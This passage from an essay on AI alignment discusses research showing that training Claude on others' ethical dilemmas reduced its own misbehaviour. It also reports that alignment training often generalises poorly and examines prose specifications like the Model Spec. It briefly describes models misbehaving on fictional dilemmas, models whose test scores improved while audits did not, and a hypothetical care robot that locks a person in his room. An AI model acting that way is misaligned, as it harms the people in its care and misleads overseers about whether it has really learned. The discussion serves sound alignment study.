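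Other evidence suggests that training can bring a model's judgment and actions closer together. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

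Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases similar to the test. This improved the models' test scores but not their results on separate audits. A model can learn the right response to a familiar kind of case without learning why it is right. For example, a care robot could learn never to use rope and then lock Walter in his room. Reasons apply even to cases that no example covers, so a model that understands that Walter's freedom matters to him has grounds to reject both using rope and locking him in.

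These findings count against the strongest version of the claim that knowing what people value is separate from caring about it. If training a model to explain good conduct to others improves its own conduct, then its knowledge of human values is more useful for shaping its preferences than the ball-bearing comparison suggests. But a fictional dilemma puts less pressure on a model than a long task with a reward at the end, and good behaviour on both wouldn't show what a much more capable system would do.

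More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can both be true, because some kinds of training carry over to some new situations, and developers can't yet reliably predict which kinds will.

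### Specifications in prose

Developers already rely on models' understanding of human values when they write down what those models should do. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, are written in ordinary language. The early discussions Barnett recalls often imagined a goal as a mathematical function, perhaps written in a programming language such as Python.

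OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

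A word like "care" would have been useless to Bensinger's seed AI, but it can guide a language model because the model has learned from millions of examples how people use the word. In this respect, Barnett's argument describes what developers now do. They rely on the model to work out most of what could go wrong with a wish, as a sensible person would, and no longer try to list it all themselves.

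A prose specification works only if the model interprets it much as people do. Developers can test this by giving a model and a varied group of people the same passage and difficult cases, then comparing their interpretations. The model has misinterpreted the text if its reading differs from one that people share. When people disagree with each other, the text itself is unclear, and the model's reading amounts to a choice among theirs. Even if the model interpreted every case as people do, developers would still have to train it to act on those interpretations.

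Prose can also leave open whose judgment counts and under what conditions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is. If Alice asks for the fast food that she earlier told her assistant to refuse, both messages are instructions, and "ordinarily" doesn't establish which one better reflects what she values. The model has to judge whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry. Its judgment can match what she would endorse only if someone has decided whether to ask her now, after she has eaten or tomorrow morning.
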